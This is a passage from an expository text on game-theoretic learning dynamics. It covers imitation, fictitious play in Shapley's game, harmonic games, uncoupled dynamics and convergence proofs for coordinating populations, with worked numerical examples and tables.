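Imitation can prevent a population from settling even when the game has an exact potential. If each of the four commuters copies whoever had the quickest trip, they repeat the same cycle as when they forgot to count their own cars. With two cars on each road, a ring-road driver copies the river-road drivers, which makes that driver's trip 5 minutes longer and lowers the potential from −80 to −85. A river-road driver then copies the one driver left on the ring road, and the cycle starts again.

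People can also go wrong by copying someone whose circumstances differ from their own. Suppose a farmer with a sunny slope earns 9 from grapes, while nine neighbours each earn 5 from wheat and would earn only 2 from grapes. All nine copy the highest earner and plant grapes. The sum of everyone's payoffs is an exact potential here, because no farmer's choice affects another's payoff. This sum falls by 3 at every switch, so it cannot explain why the farmers settle.

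Both problems disappear if agents copy the highest earner only when doing so would raise their own payoff, a rule called rational imitation. The commuters then stay put with two cars on the river road, and the nine farmers keep growing wheat. Because every switch is a better reply, rational imitators must eventually stop switching in any finite game with a potential function. Like blind imitators, they can still get stuck outside equilibrium if nobody is using a better road.

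Sakhaei and colleagues describe the same contrast in spatial public goods games. Each agent belongs to a group centred on itself and one centred on each of its neighbours, and can contribute to all of them. Each group's contributions are multiplied and shared equally among its members, including those who gave nothing. A free rider with many contributing neighbours may earn more than any contributor nearby. If another of its neighbours starts to contribute, the free rider earns even more, and a contributor may then copy it and stop contributing, so blind imitators may never settle.

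Rational imitators do settle in these games. In the standard version, the return on an agent's own contributions doesn't depend on what others give, so contributing either always raises that agent's payoff or never does. A rational imitator can therefore switch at most once.

Copying is less likely to keep a population from settling when agents benefit from making the same choice. In the messaging-app game, a new user of app 1 raises the earnings of friends on app 1 and lowers those of friends on app 0, so anyone who was ready to copy a user of app 1 remains ready to do so. According to *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023), payoffs that reward coordination are the only setting in which imitators are guaranteed to settle. Sakhaei and colleagues extend the result to networks that mix blind imitators, rational imitators and best responders. They prove,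 without needing a potential function, that these networks almost surely settle under such payoffs.

In other settings, imitators may settle on a bad outcome. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) studies the best-shot game, in which anyone can provide a good at a cost *c* below 1. An agent gets a benefit of 1 if it or a neighbour provides the good, so a provider earns 1 − *c* and a free rider next to a provider earns 1. Providers therefore copy free riders, but never the reverse. In a well-mixed approximation, the share of providers ρ changes at a rate proportional to −*c*ρ(1 − ρ), so it falls to zero unless everyone provides at the start. Once nobody provides, all agents earn nothing and have nobody better off to copy, although any one of them would gain 1 − *c* by providing the good.

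Adding imitators to a mix of conformists and nonconformists can also leave a population without an equilibrium. In an example from *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022), the number of cooperators keeps moving between 25 and 32. All the conformists and one type of nonconformist eventually stop switching strategies, but the imitators and the other nonconformists never do.

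### Fluctuations in larger populations

The commuters' cycle matters less as their number grows. With 400 commuters on wider roads, each extra car might add a tenth of a minute to the river-road trip instead of 10 minutes. The ring road still takes 25 minutes, so the two times are equal when 250 cars take the river road. If drivers choose the river road when the times are equal, the number there alternates between 250 and 251. The drivers never stop switching, but the share on the river road varies by only a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 25 points when there were four commuters.

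In *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) proved a similar result for mixed populations of conformists and nonconformists. In their model, everyone observes the whole population, and one randomly drawn agent reconsiders its decision at each step. Each type's threshold and share of the population stay fixed as the population grows.

In one example, 60 per cent of the population are nonconformists, who play A if at most 85 per cent of the others do. Another 30 per cent are conformists with a threshold of 75 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent are conformists with a threshold of 35 per cent. In the mean dynamic, the share playing A moves towards the share who currently want to play A.

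| Share playing A | Who wants to play A | Share that the population moves towards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | Nonconformists | 60% |
| 35% to 75% | Nonconformists and conformists with the lower threshold | 70% |
| 75% to 85% | Everyone | 100% |
| Above 85% | Conformists | 40% |

A population that starts with less than 75 per cent choosing A settles at 70 per cent. One that starts above 75 per cent settles at 85 per cent, because everyone wants A when the share is just below 85 per cent and the nonconformists want to leave A when it is just above. The share cannot cycle, because it would have to rise through some level and also fall through that same level, and its direction depends only on its current value.

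Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that the mean dynamic always converges in such populations if the types' thresholds are distinct and do not equal certain sums of the types' population shares. They then used a theorem by Roth and Sandholm that relates the long-run behaviour of large finite populations to their mean dynamic. They concluded that, for any margin around the equilibria of the mean dynamic, the share of time the population spends within that margin in the long run approaches 1 as the population grows.

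They summarise this by saying that the amplitude of the fluctuations, meaning fluctuations in the share of the population playing A, converges to zero with probability one. Individuals may keep switching, and the result about time does not rule out rare larger swings in a finite population. It also does not give a population size at which fluctuations become negligible.

A modest increase in population size is sometimes enough to end the fluctuations. In another of the paper's examples, the share of agents playing A can fluctuate around 6/7 in populations of 28 or 56, but not in larger ones. The same happens if we double the number of agents of every type in the 42-agent example and keep the thresholds fixed as shares of the other agents. With 84 agents, there is an equilibrium with 19 A-players in place of the first fluctuating set, and another with 37 in place of the second. In the original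 population, one extra nonconformist playing A was enough to make a conformist switch to A. The gap between their thresholds is now about two agents instead of one, so the nonconformists can stop switching to A before the number of A-players reaches the conformists' threshold.

### Large populations with imitators

*From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) extended the result to populations that also contain imitators, who copy the highest earner. Payoffs must change linearly with the share playing A. The proof also excludes certain coincidences, such as one type's payoff from A equalling some type's payoff from B at every share. If such payoffs are the highest over some range, imitators have no reason to prefer either choice there, and even the mean dynamic may fluctuate forever.

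The paper's example is a community whose members can enrol for a free flu jab, cancel and enrol again. Imitators make up 69 per cent of the population, nonconformists 19 per cent and conformists 12 per cent. In simulations with 100, 200 and 400 people, enrolment fluctuated less in larger populations. In the mean dynamic, enrolment settles at about 28.6 per cent.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) studied populations made up only of such imitators in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*. The payoffs can be any polynomial functions of the share playing A. The proof assumes that a choice earns the most when everyone makes it. It also assumes that wherever the highest payoffs from A and B are equal, only one type earns the highest payoff from A, only one type earns the highest payoff from B, and the two payoff curves cross rather than touch. In the mean dynamic, the population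 moves towards whichever choice the top earner plays, so it settles at a crossing or with everyone making the same choice.

In one example with six types, a population that starts with 35 per cent playing A moves towards a crossing at 50.9 per cent. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated it 100 times for each of four population sizes between 40 and 320. The highest and lowest shares recorded late in the runs were closer together in larger populations.

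### What large swings in real populations might mean

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi infer from the flu example that large swings in real enrolment probably have outside causes, such as a rise in infections, a policy change or a supply problem, and are not due to social learning alone. They also suggest that where large swings occur, people's payoffs may not be linear in the share of adopters. Their later paper weakens the second explanation for populations of imitators, because fluctuations vanish in those populations even with polynomial payoffs.

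The inference also depends on how people revise their choices. If many people respond to the same figures before anyone sees the result, they can overshoot together, as the 300 ice-cream sellers did. A larger population does not prevent this.

Whether fluctuations vanish also depends on who observes whom. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave open whether they vanish in structured populations, such as networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. They do not vanish in every network. Suppose a fashion designer wears whichever of two colours is less common among the followers, while each follower copies the designer and has no other neighbours. If the designer wears red, the followers gradually change to red. Once more than half wear red, the designer switches to blue at his or her next turn, and the followers start to change to blue.

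The designer must wait for a turn like everyone else, and the followers keep changing in the meantime. If everyone is equally likely to get each turn, a large following will on average reach 75 per cent red before the designer switches to blue, and fall to 25 per cent red before the designer switches back. These averages don't depend on the number of followers.

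## Games whose incentives run in circles

The fashion designer and the followers keep changing colour because each change gives somebody a reason to make the next one. Rock-paper-scissors works the same way with two agents. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and whoever is losing switches to a best response.

| Row | Column | Winner | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | scissors | Row | Column to paper |
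| rock | paper | Column | Row to scissors |
| scissors | paper | Row | Column to rock |
| scissors | rock | Column | Row to paper |
| paper | rock | Row | Column to scissors |
| paper | scissors | Column | Row to rock |

Each switch raises the switcher's payoff by 2, and the sixth switch brings them back to the first line. No function can rise at every step of a closed loop, so this game, like matching pennies, has none of the four kinds of potential.

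A game without an exact potential does not necessarily cycle. Yildiz's altered Prisoner's Dilemma has no exact potential, yet both agents defect after at most two switches. A population can also escape a loop of strict improvements. The friends with thresholds 1 and 3 could keep arriving at the party and leaving it, but if they take turns at random, they almost surely settle eventually. Play in rock-paper-scissors can never settle, because at least one player has a better reply in each of its nine states.

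### Shapley's game

The average frequencies of agents' choices might settle even when the choices themselves do not. This is most likely under fictitious play, in which agents best-respond to the others' past frequencies, but Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963) presents a game where even the averages fail to converge. *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes the game as one in which one agent wants to copy the other, who wants to be one choice ahead.

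In a simple version, two players, Row and Column, each choose 1, 2 or 3, with 1 following 3. Row earns a payoff of 1 by matching Column, Column earns 1 by choosing the number after Row's, and each earns nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3. In this example, both start with 1 and keep their current number when indifferent.

| Rounds | Row, Column | Length of run | Row's past use of 1, 2 and 3 by the end |
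|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2–3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 4–7 | 2, 2 | 4 | 43%, 57%, 0% |
| 8–14 | 2, 3 | 7 | 21%, 79%, 0% |
| 15–26 | 3, 3 | 12 | 12%, 42%, 46% |
| 27–45 | 3, 1 | 19 | 7%, 24%, 69% |
| 46–74 | 1, 1 | 29 | 43%, 15%, 42% |
| 75–118 | 1, 2 | 44 | 64%, 9%, 26% |
| 119–184 | 2, 2 | 66 | 41%, 42%, 17% |
| 185–282 | 2, 3 | 98 | 27%, 62%, 11% |

When Row switches to action 3 in round 15, it has already played action 2 eleven times. Column keeps responding to those earlier plays until Row has played action 3 twelve times. During that time Column also plays action 3 twelve more times, so the count for Column's next action will take longer to overtake its count for action 3.

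From the fifth run on, each run's length is the sum of the previous run's length, the length of the run three places back, and 3 (for example, 98 = 66 + 29 + 3). The ratio of each length to the previous one therefore approaches about 1.47, the real solution of λ³ = λ² + 1. When a run ends, it makes up about 32 per cent of all rounds so far, however long the agents have been playing. The share of rounds in which Row has made each choice therefore keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent and never converges to one third.

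The agents earn more in total by cycling than they would in equilibrium. One or the other earns 1 in each round, whereas their combined equilibrium payoff averages only 2/3.

People may not behave as learning theory predicts. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two three-choice games. Theory predicted that learning would be unstable in one of the games if payoffs were high enough. The data contained strong cycles, but average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment.

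### Zero-sum games

In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent wins what the other loses. If Column's switch makes some move more attractive to Row, then Row's move makes Column's switch less attractive by the same amount. An exact potential requires these two effects to be equal, so both must be zero. A zero-sum game has an exact potential only if neither agent's choice affects the other's incentives. This is the case when two agents each name a number and the agent with the larger number wins the difference.

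Under fictitious play, the agents' average play nevertheless converges in every finite two-agent zero-sum game, a result Daskalakis and Pan credit to Julia Robinson. Matching pennies shows how this differs from Shapley's game. If both agents start with heads, the first runs last 1, 2, 4 and 6 rounds, and each later run is two rounds longer than the one before. The agents cycle forever, but each run is a smaller share of all the rounds so far. After 100 runs, or 9,901 rounds, Row's share of heads is within about one percentage point of half.

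The averages can settle very slowly when there are more choices. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after *t* rounds shrinks like *t*^(−1/2). Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game of *n* choices in which the error can shrink only like *t*^(−1/*n*) if ties are broken in a certain way. At that rate, with ten choices, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

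### The opposite of a potential game

A harmonic game is what remains of a game after Candogan and colleagues' decomposition removes its potential and nonstrategic parts. In every state of a harmonic game, the gains from all possible single-agent switches add up to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, when Row plays rock and Column plays scissors, Row would lose 2 by switching to paper and 1 by switching to scissors, while Column would gain 2 by switching to paper and 1 by switching to rock.

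A finite game with a potential always has a state where no agent can gain by switching alone. In a harmonic game, if one switch from a state would hurt the agent who made it, some other switch from that state must benefit the agent who makes it. A state in a harmonic game can therefore be a pure equilibrium only if every agent is indifferent between all its choices there.

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, use a wider definition that gives each choice a positive weight in the sum. It covers every two-agent zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both agents use all their choices, but it does not cover Shapley's game. When Row plays 2 and Column plays 1 in that game, each agent can raise its payoff by switching and no switch lowers it, so no positive weights can make the sum zero. Incentives can therefore run in circles in games that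 are not harmonic.

### Play that keeps coming back

Under exponential weights in continuous time, the logarithm of the probability that agent *i* puts on choice *a* changes at the rate

d ln *x*ᵢ(*a*)/d*t* = *u*ᵢ(*a*, *x*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*x*),

which is what the agent would gain on average by always playing *a*. Adding these rates over all agents and choices gives the expected sum of the gains from every switch. In a harmonic game with equal weights this sum is zero, so the product of all the probabilities never changes.

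In matching pennies, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that Row and Column play heads. The quantity *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) stays constant during play. It equals 0.04 at *x* = 0.8 and *y* = 0.5 but 0.0625 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 0.5, so play that starts at (0.8, 0.5) can't reach the equilibrium. It moves through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), then returns to (0.8, 0.5) and repeats.

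With more agents or choices, the path may not close exactly. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) proved in *A geometric decomposition of finite games* that, from almost every starting point, it still returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence. The proof uses a measure of volume suited to exponential weights, under which a small region of starting points keeps its volume as play moves it. The constant keeps the region away from the edges, where some probability would be zero. The region therefore has limited room to move in and must eventually overlap its earlier positions.

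The later paper by Legacci and colleagues extends recurrence to the continuous-time version of every follow-the-regularised-leader rule, in all harmonic games under the wider definition. But the result depends on exact payoffs. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) reports that even a little noise tends to make play drift towards the edges instead.

### Looking one step ahead

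When agents learn in rounds, they overshoot, so play moves away from equilibrium instead of recurring. Suppose that in each round of matching pennies, both agents change their probability of heads by η times the payoff advantage of heads. Legacci and colleagues calculate that each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 16η². With η = 0.05, it grows by 4 per cent a round until one agent's probability of heads reaches 0 or 1, and the agents end up cycling endlessly through best responses.

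A small change to the procedure reverses this. Each agent works out where the ordinary step would lead, then returns to its starting point and takes the step using the payoffs at the anticipated point. In matching pennies the multiplier becomes 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴, so with η = 0.05 the squared distance shrinks by about 4 per cent a round. An "optimistic" version avoids the extra payoff calculation by reusing the payoffs from the previous round's anticipated point.

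Legacci and colleagues proved that both versions approach the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game if the learning rates are small enough, and conjectured that they do so exponentially fast. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture under a mild condition on the game in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. They also showed that play converges to a single equilibrium, which can be calculated from the starting point. These guarantees assume that agents observe expected payoffs exactly. According to the 2024 paper on decomposition, the optimistic version diverges in zero-sum games like matching pennies when agents can't do this.

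### Not knowing what the others want

Potential games and harmonic games need different rules, which raises the question of whether one rule could work in every game. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) study rules they call uncoupled, which let an agent use its own payoff function and everyone's current strategies, but not the other agents' payoff functions. Best response, fictitious play and exponential weights are all uncoupled.

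Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem concerns deterministic, smooth rules in continuous time, where movement depends only on the current state. It considers families of games that each have one equilibrium. The rule must converge to that equilibrium from every starting point, and the equilibrium must be linearly stable, meaning that small deviations die out exponentially. They construct particular games and show that, in any neighbourhood of one of these games, however small, no uncoupled rule meets both requirements for every game.

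One of these games has three agents in a circle. Each chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next agent. In equilibrium, all three agents choose each action with probability one half.

1. A slight change to the third agent's payoffs moves the equilibrium to a state where the first agent picks its first action with probability 0.51 and the others still toss fair coins.
2. A convergent rule must let the first agent rest there.
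3. The first agent's payoffs are the same in both games. Since it cannot take the third agent's payoffs into account, it must also stand still at that state in the original game.
4. The same holds for every probability near ½, so a small change in the first agent's own probability has no direct effect on its movement. The other two agents are in the same position.
5. Stability requires these three direct effects to have a negative sum, but the sum is zero.

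The proof does not assume that agents try to raise their payoffs. The obstacle is that agents lack information about each other's payoffs. If everyone knew all the payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move straight towards it. The theorem does not rule out convergence in narrower families of games, such as two-agent potential or zero-sum games, where an agent can infer a good deal about the other's incentives from its own payoffs.

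### Random search with a memory

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, allow agents to randomise in discrete rounds, but this doesn't guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium if agents respond only to the last round. An agent that is best-responding cannot tell whether the others are too, so it has to repeat its action in case the state is an equilibrium. In some games, this prevents agents from reaching the only pure equilibrium from any other state.

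Remembering two rounds solves the problem. An agent repeats its choice if no agent changed its choice between the last two rounds and its own choice is a best response. Otherwise, it picks at random from all its choices. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the agents will almost surely play one twice in a row by chance eventually, and then stay there.

This is exhaustive search, and it can be very slow. With ten agents, three choices each and a single pure equilibrium, a random round hits the equilibrium with probability 1 in 59,049. The agents need two hits in a row, which takes around 3.5 billion rounds.

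Agents who recall enough recent rounds can make their average play converge to an approximate mixed equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to make the probabilities agents use in each round converge in every game. A finite memory is enough if agents can choose what to keep in it, because they can store a successful pattern and stop updating it.

### Knowing everything and still failing

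Conley's theorem gives every continuous, deterministic process on a space like that of mixed strategies a Lyapunov function. However, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) explains that this function changes only outside the chain recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if the process can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges. When exponential weights keep returning in a harmonic game, every state is chain recurrent, so the function is constant and gives no information about where play goes.

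*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) shows that some games have no continuous, deterministic process without memory whose chain recurrent states are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, even if agents know everyone's payoffs. The counterexample is a three-by-three variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. A continuous process that drew every starting point to the whole loop would have to create a hole in the space of mixed strategies, which has none, so from some starting points the process must stay away from the loop.

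The word "exactly" matters because a process that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium from every starting point does converge to Nash equilibrium in this game. The theorem doesn't rule this process out because it moves away from every other equilibrium, even if it starts there. For nondegenerate games, whose equilibria are isolated, Milionis and colleagues construct a process that meets the full requirement by heading for one equilibrium but slowing to a stop at any other. But constructing it requires first computing an equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem.

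They also proved that, for a set of games with positive measure, no process has chain recurrent states that are exactly the approximate equilibria. Some of these games are nondegenerate, so a process can still bring play to an exact equilibrium in them.

### Correlated equilibrium

Uncoupled rules can guarantee more if the target is weaker, such as correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a state from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain on average by disobeying.

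In Shapley's game, the mediator can roll a die to pick one of the six states in the loop. If Row is told to play 1, Column is equally likely to have been told 1 or 2. Row earns 1/2 on average by obeying, 1/2 by playing 2 and nothing by playing 3, so it can't gain by disobeying. The same reasoning applies to Column. Each agent earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

Hart and Mas-Colell cite several uncoupled rules under which the record of joint play converges to the set of correlated equilibria in every game. The agents need no mediator because they coordinate through their shared history. The record may keep moving within the set, and the agents' choices need not settle.

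These rules must keep swap regret low, which is a demanding requirement. An agent's swap regret is what it would have gained by replacing its past choices according to a fixed scheme, such as playing 3 whenever it had played 1. Garrido-Merchán stresses that keeping ordinary regret low, as exponential weights does, leads only to coarse correlated equilibria, where agents must decide whether to obey their instructions before hearing them.

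Low ordinary regret can be a very weak guarantee. Piliouras and colleagues construct rules with low ordinary regret whose records of play converge to coarse correlated equilibria containing only strictly dominated choices, which are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. They also show that play can remain chaotic even when swap regret falls at the best possible rate.

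## Proving convergence without an exact potential

Suppose Ann uses whichever of two messaging apps Bob uses, Bob copies Cara, and Cara copies Ann. Ann and Cara start on app 1 and Bob on app 0, and they take turns updating their choice in a fixed order.

| Turn | Who switches | Ann, Bob and Cara afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | Ann | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Cara | 0, 1, 0 |
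| 4 | Ann | 1, 1, 0 |
| 5 | Bob | 1, 0, 0 |
| 6 | Cara | 1, 0, 1 |

If each friend wants to match the friend they copy, all six switches are better replies. Because these switches return the friends to where they began, this game has no potential of any kind.

The three friends still settle if they take turns at random. Whenever they disagree, one friend differs from the other two. If that friend gets the next turn, which happens with probability 1/3, all three agree and stop. Otherwise they still disagree, and the odds for the next turn are the same. So they need three turns on average, and the chance that they still disagree after ten is less than 2 per cent.

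### Coordinating populations

The ring of copiers comes from Sakhaei and colleagues, who proved that a whole class of such populations settles. They call an agent coordinating if it only ever starts to want a choice that somebody else, or the agent itself, has newly adopted. Let *f*ᵢ(*y*) be the choice that agent *i* wants in state *y*, and let *K*(*z*, *y*) be the set of choices that at least one agent makes in state *z* but did not make in *y*. Agent *i* is coordinating if, for every pair of states,

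*f*ᵢ(*z*) is either *f*ᵢ(*y*) or a member of *K*(*z*, *y*).

Ann meets this condition because she wants a different app only after Bob has adopted it. An agent that prefers the rarest colour doesn't, because it may start to want blue when others adopt red.

The proof adds agents to a satisfied group one at a time. Suppose agents 1 to *q* are satisfied and agent *q* + 1 gets a turn.

1. If agent *q* + 1 keeps its choice, the group of *q* + 1 agents is satisfied.
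2. If it switches to some choice B, then B is the only choice that anyone has newly adopted. Each earlier member therefore either still wants its current choice or now wants B.
3. The earlier members take turns, and any who switch also switch to B. Since only B gains users, an agent who has switched to B continues to want it.
4. Each earlier member switches at most once, so *q* rounds of turns are enough to satisfy all *q* + 1 agents.

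For three agents, this gives the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, which leads to an equilibrium from every starting state. When turns are random, this order almost surely occurs eventually.

The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes. For ten agents the order has 295 turns, and any particular run of 295 random turns has a probability of 1 in 10²⁹⁵. Populations can settle much sooner through other sequences, as the three copiers usually do.

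### Which rules qualify

Sakhaei and colleagues show that the property holds for networks that mix best responders, imitators and rational imitators, provided that agents have two choices and matching a neighbour gives an agent at least as high a payoff as either kind of mismatch. Every agent's payoffs must meet this condition, because an imitator's decision depends on its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own.

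How agents break ties also matters. An indifferent agent may keep its current choice or copy a particular neighbour, but it may not choose the opposite of what a neighbour does.

A third choice can break the property. Suppose Ann gets 3 for each friend who shares app 1 with her, 2 for each on app 0 and 1 for each on app 2. Four friends use app 0 and two use app 1, so she prefers app 0, which gives her 8, to app 1, which gives her 6. Two friends then leave app 0 for app 2. App 0 now gives her only 4, so she prefers app 1, although nobody has switched to it.

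The same problem affects one of Sakhaei and colleagues' examples, in which agents copy the most common of four choices among their neighbours. If four neighbours choose 1 and three choose 2, an agent prefers 1. If two of the four then switch to 3, the agent prefers 2, even though no neighbour has switched to 2. So this is not a coordinating population, although the paper lists it as one. It still converges, because every switch increases the number of neighbouring pairs who agree, which makes this number a potential.

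Nonconformists aren't coordinating either, yet networks of them converge. The coordinating property is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Sakhaei and colleagues leave open whether a corresponding property exists for nonconformists.

### Steering with incentives

A planner may want a settled population to move to a particular choice, such as a safer app. In a coordinating population at equilibrium, a reward for that choice can only cause switches towards it. The population then settles in the same state whatever the order of turns, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. The planner can therefore predict the effect of a reward by simulating a single order.

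Sakhaei and colleagues use this in an algorithm that rewards one agent at a time. For each candidate, it simulates how many agents would end up making the desired choice, then picks the candidate with the highest value of

(number of additional agents who adopt the choice) / (reward needed)^β.

An earlier algorithm uses the rise in a potential function in place of the number of adopters.

The square of four conformists shows how the exponent β matters. Suppose *a* and *c* get 3 for each neighbour they match on choice 1 and 2 for each they match on choice 0, while *b* and *d* get 2 for each match on choice 1 and 3 for each on choice 0. Everyone starts at 0. The other three follow if *b* is persuaded to switch, which takes an incentive of just over 6, but nobody follows if *a* is persuaded instead, which takes just over 4.

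With β = 1, the algorithm picks *b* (4/6 against 1/4) and spends 6. With β = 4, it picks *a* (1/4⁴ against 4/6⁴) and spends 4. Since *b* now has one neighbour at 1, persuading *b* costs only another 1, and *c* and *d* follow. The total is 5, the lowest possible apart from the small excess needed to break ties.

In simulations on random networks, the new algorithm came close to the best solution in groups small enough for an exhaustive search. It performed about as well as the potential-based algorithm, and sometimes better. It also works in networks that mix best responders and imitators, for which nobody had found a potential. No reward can help if everyone imitates and nobody makes the desired choice, because there is nobody to copy it from.

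### One way out of every state

The copiers' game is weakly acyclic, which means that from every state some sequence of better replies leads to a pure equilibrium. The finite improvement property is stronger because it requires every sequence of better replies to end. In a weakly acyclic game, a fixed order of turns may produce an endless loop, but agents almost surely settle if every better reply has a fixed positive chance of being the next switch.

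Milchtaich shows that weak acyclicity is equivalent to having a weak potential, a function that increases with at least one better reply from every state that isn't an equilibrium. One weak potential is the negative of the smallest number of better replies needed to reach an equilibrium. For the copiers, it is 0 when they all agree and −1 otherwise.

Weak acyclicity also holds exactly when there is a priority rule under which every allowed path ends. Such a rule forbids some better replies but always allows at least one when any agent is unsatisfied. For example, if only the friend who differs from the other two may switch, the copiers stop after one switch.

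Games in which people move in sequence and see all earlier moves are a large class of examples. Suppose Ann goes to café A or B, and Bob sees where she is before deciding whether to join her. Ann wants company and Bob wants to be alone. Bob chooses a plan that covers both cafés, and he starts with "avoid her at A, join her at B".

Ann, who is at A, moves to B. Bob then changes his plan for B from joining her to avoiding her. He also changes his plan for A from avoiding to joining, which makes no difference to him while she is at B. Ann moves back to A, Bob reverses both parts of his plan, and they are where they started. All four switches are best responses. If Bob may change only the part of his plan that applies to Ann's current café, he soon plans to avoid her at both, and they stop. Milchtaich's general rule likewise forbids changes of plan that don't help, and under it every path ends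 in any finite game of this kind.

We can count how often these properties hold in small random games, with two choices per agent and payoffs drawn independently from a continuous range.

| Number of agents | Games with the finite improvement property | Games with a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 45.5% | 76.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 70.4% |

With two or three agents, every game in the last column is weakly acyclic. Agents can fail to reach an equilibrium only if they are trapped in a set of states that contains a loop. No state in that set can be one switch away from an equilibrium, because the agents could then escape by making that switch. With three agents, this leaves only four of the eight states, and those four do not form a loop. With four agents, such traps are possible, but fewer than 1 per cent of games have both a trap and an equilibrium.

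Weak acyclicity remains common while the finite improvement property becomes rare. Every weakly acyclic game has a pure equilibrium, so the share of games that are weakly acyclic cannot exceed the share with a pure equilibrium, which falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as the number of agents grows.

The count assumes that payoffs never tie. *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* (Kukushkin, 2017) gives a three-agent game with many ties. Two of its eight states are equilibria. The other six form a loop with only one better reply in each state, so agents who enter the loop never leave it.

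### Strategic complements

A game has strategic complements if each agent finds higher choices more attractive when others make higher choices. Conformists choosing between 0 and 1 play such a game, as do neighbours who turn up their music to drown out each other's.

If there are finitely many levels and best responses are unique, two sweeps lead to an equilibrium from any state. In the first, only agents who want a higher level take turns moving, until nobody wants to move up. In the second, agents who want a lower level take turns. A downward move never raises the level another agent wants, so nobody wants to move up again, and the sweep ends at an equilibrium. Such games are therefore weakly acyclic, even when influence runs one way, as it does among the copiers.

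Kukushkin extends this kind of result to infinitely many choices, under technical conditions that do not require a best response to exist. Agents can then get arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria in a finite number of better replies.

The argument can also work when outside influences keep changing. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, study conformists whose thresholds vary with an outside signal. They proved that such a network almost surely reaches agreement, however the signal varies within a given range, if two conditions hold. First, for every division of the agents into two camps, at least one agent must want to change sides even when the signal favours their current side as strongly as it can. Second, the signal must be unable to make some agents insist on one choice while others insist on the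 opposite one.

For example, suppose three friends are choosing between two apps. Each friend watches the other two, and an advertiser's influence on each friend is always weaker than that of the other two together. Whenever they disagree, the odd one out wants to join the other two. The friends almost surely come to agree, although the advertiser may affect which app they choose.

### Best-response potentials

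Some functions rise whenever an agent switches to a best response but may fall when it makes a smaller improvement. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* (Kukushkin, 2005) constructs such a function for games in which each agent responds to a weighted sum of the others' choices.

Let *x*ⱼ be the volume of resident *j*'s music in a block of flats, and let *a*ᵢⱼ measure how well *j*'s music carries to *i*. Resident *i* hears noise *s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ and has a best volume *r*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) that rises with it. Kukushkin requires reciprocity, *a*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼᵢ, which is plausible if the weights depend mainly on distance. If the noise ranges from *s*ᵢ⁻ to *s*ᵢ⁺, the potential is

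*P*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + Σᵢ [*F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ⁺*x*ᵢ],

where the first sum runs over pairs of residents and *F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the integral of min(*x*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ(*s*)) over the range of noise.

Suppose the noise Ann hears, *s*, can range from 0 to 20 and is now 4. Her best volume is 1 + *s*/2, which is 3. The part of *P* that depends on her volume is 8 at volume 3, 4 at volume 5 and 0 at volume 0. If she turns her music down from 5 to 3, *P* rises by 4. But if she prefers volume 0 to volume 5, turning the music off also makes her better off, and it lowers *P* by 4. *P* therefore guarantees convergence only for residents who switch to their best volume. If there are finitely many volumes, every sequence of such switches ends at an equilibrium.

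The weights may be negative, so one game can contain both strategic complements and strategic substitutes, where higher choices by others make lower choices more attractive. With two choices and all weights equal to 1, the formula gives the threshold potential for conformists, apart from the rounding term of ½. With weights of −1, it gives the nonconformist version. A link between a conformist and a nonconformist would need a weight of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, which violates reciprocity.

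### Nearly a potential

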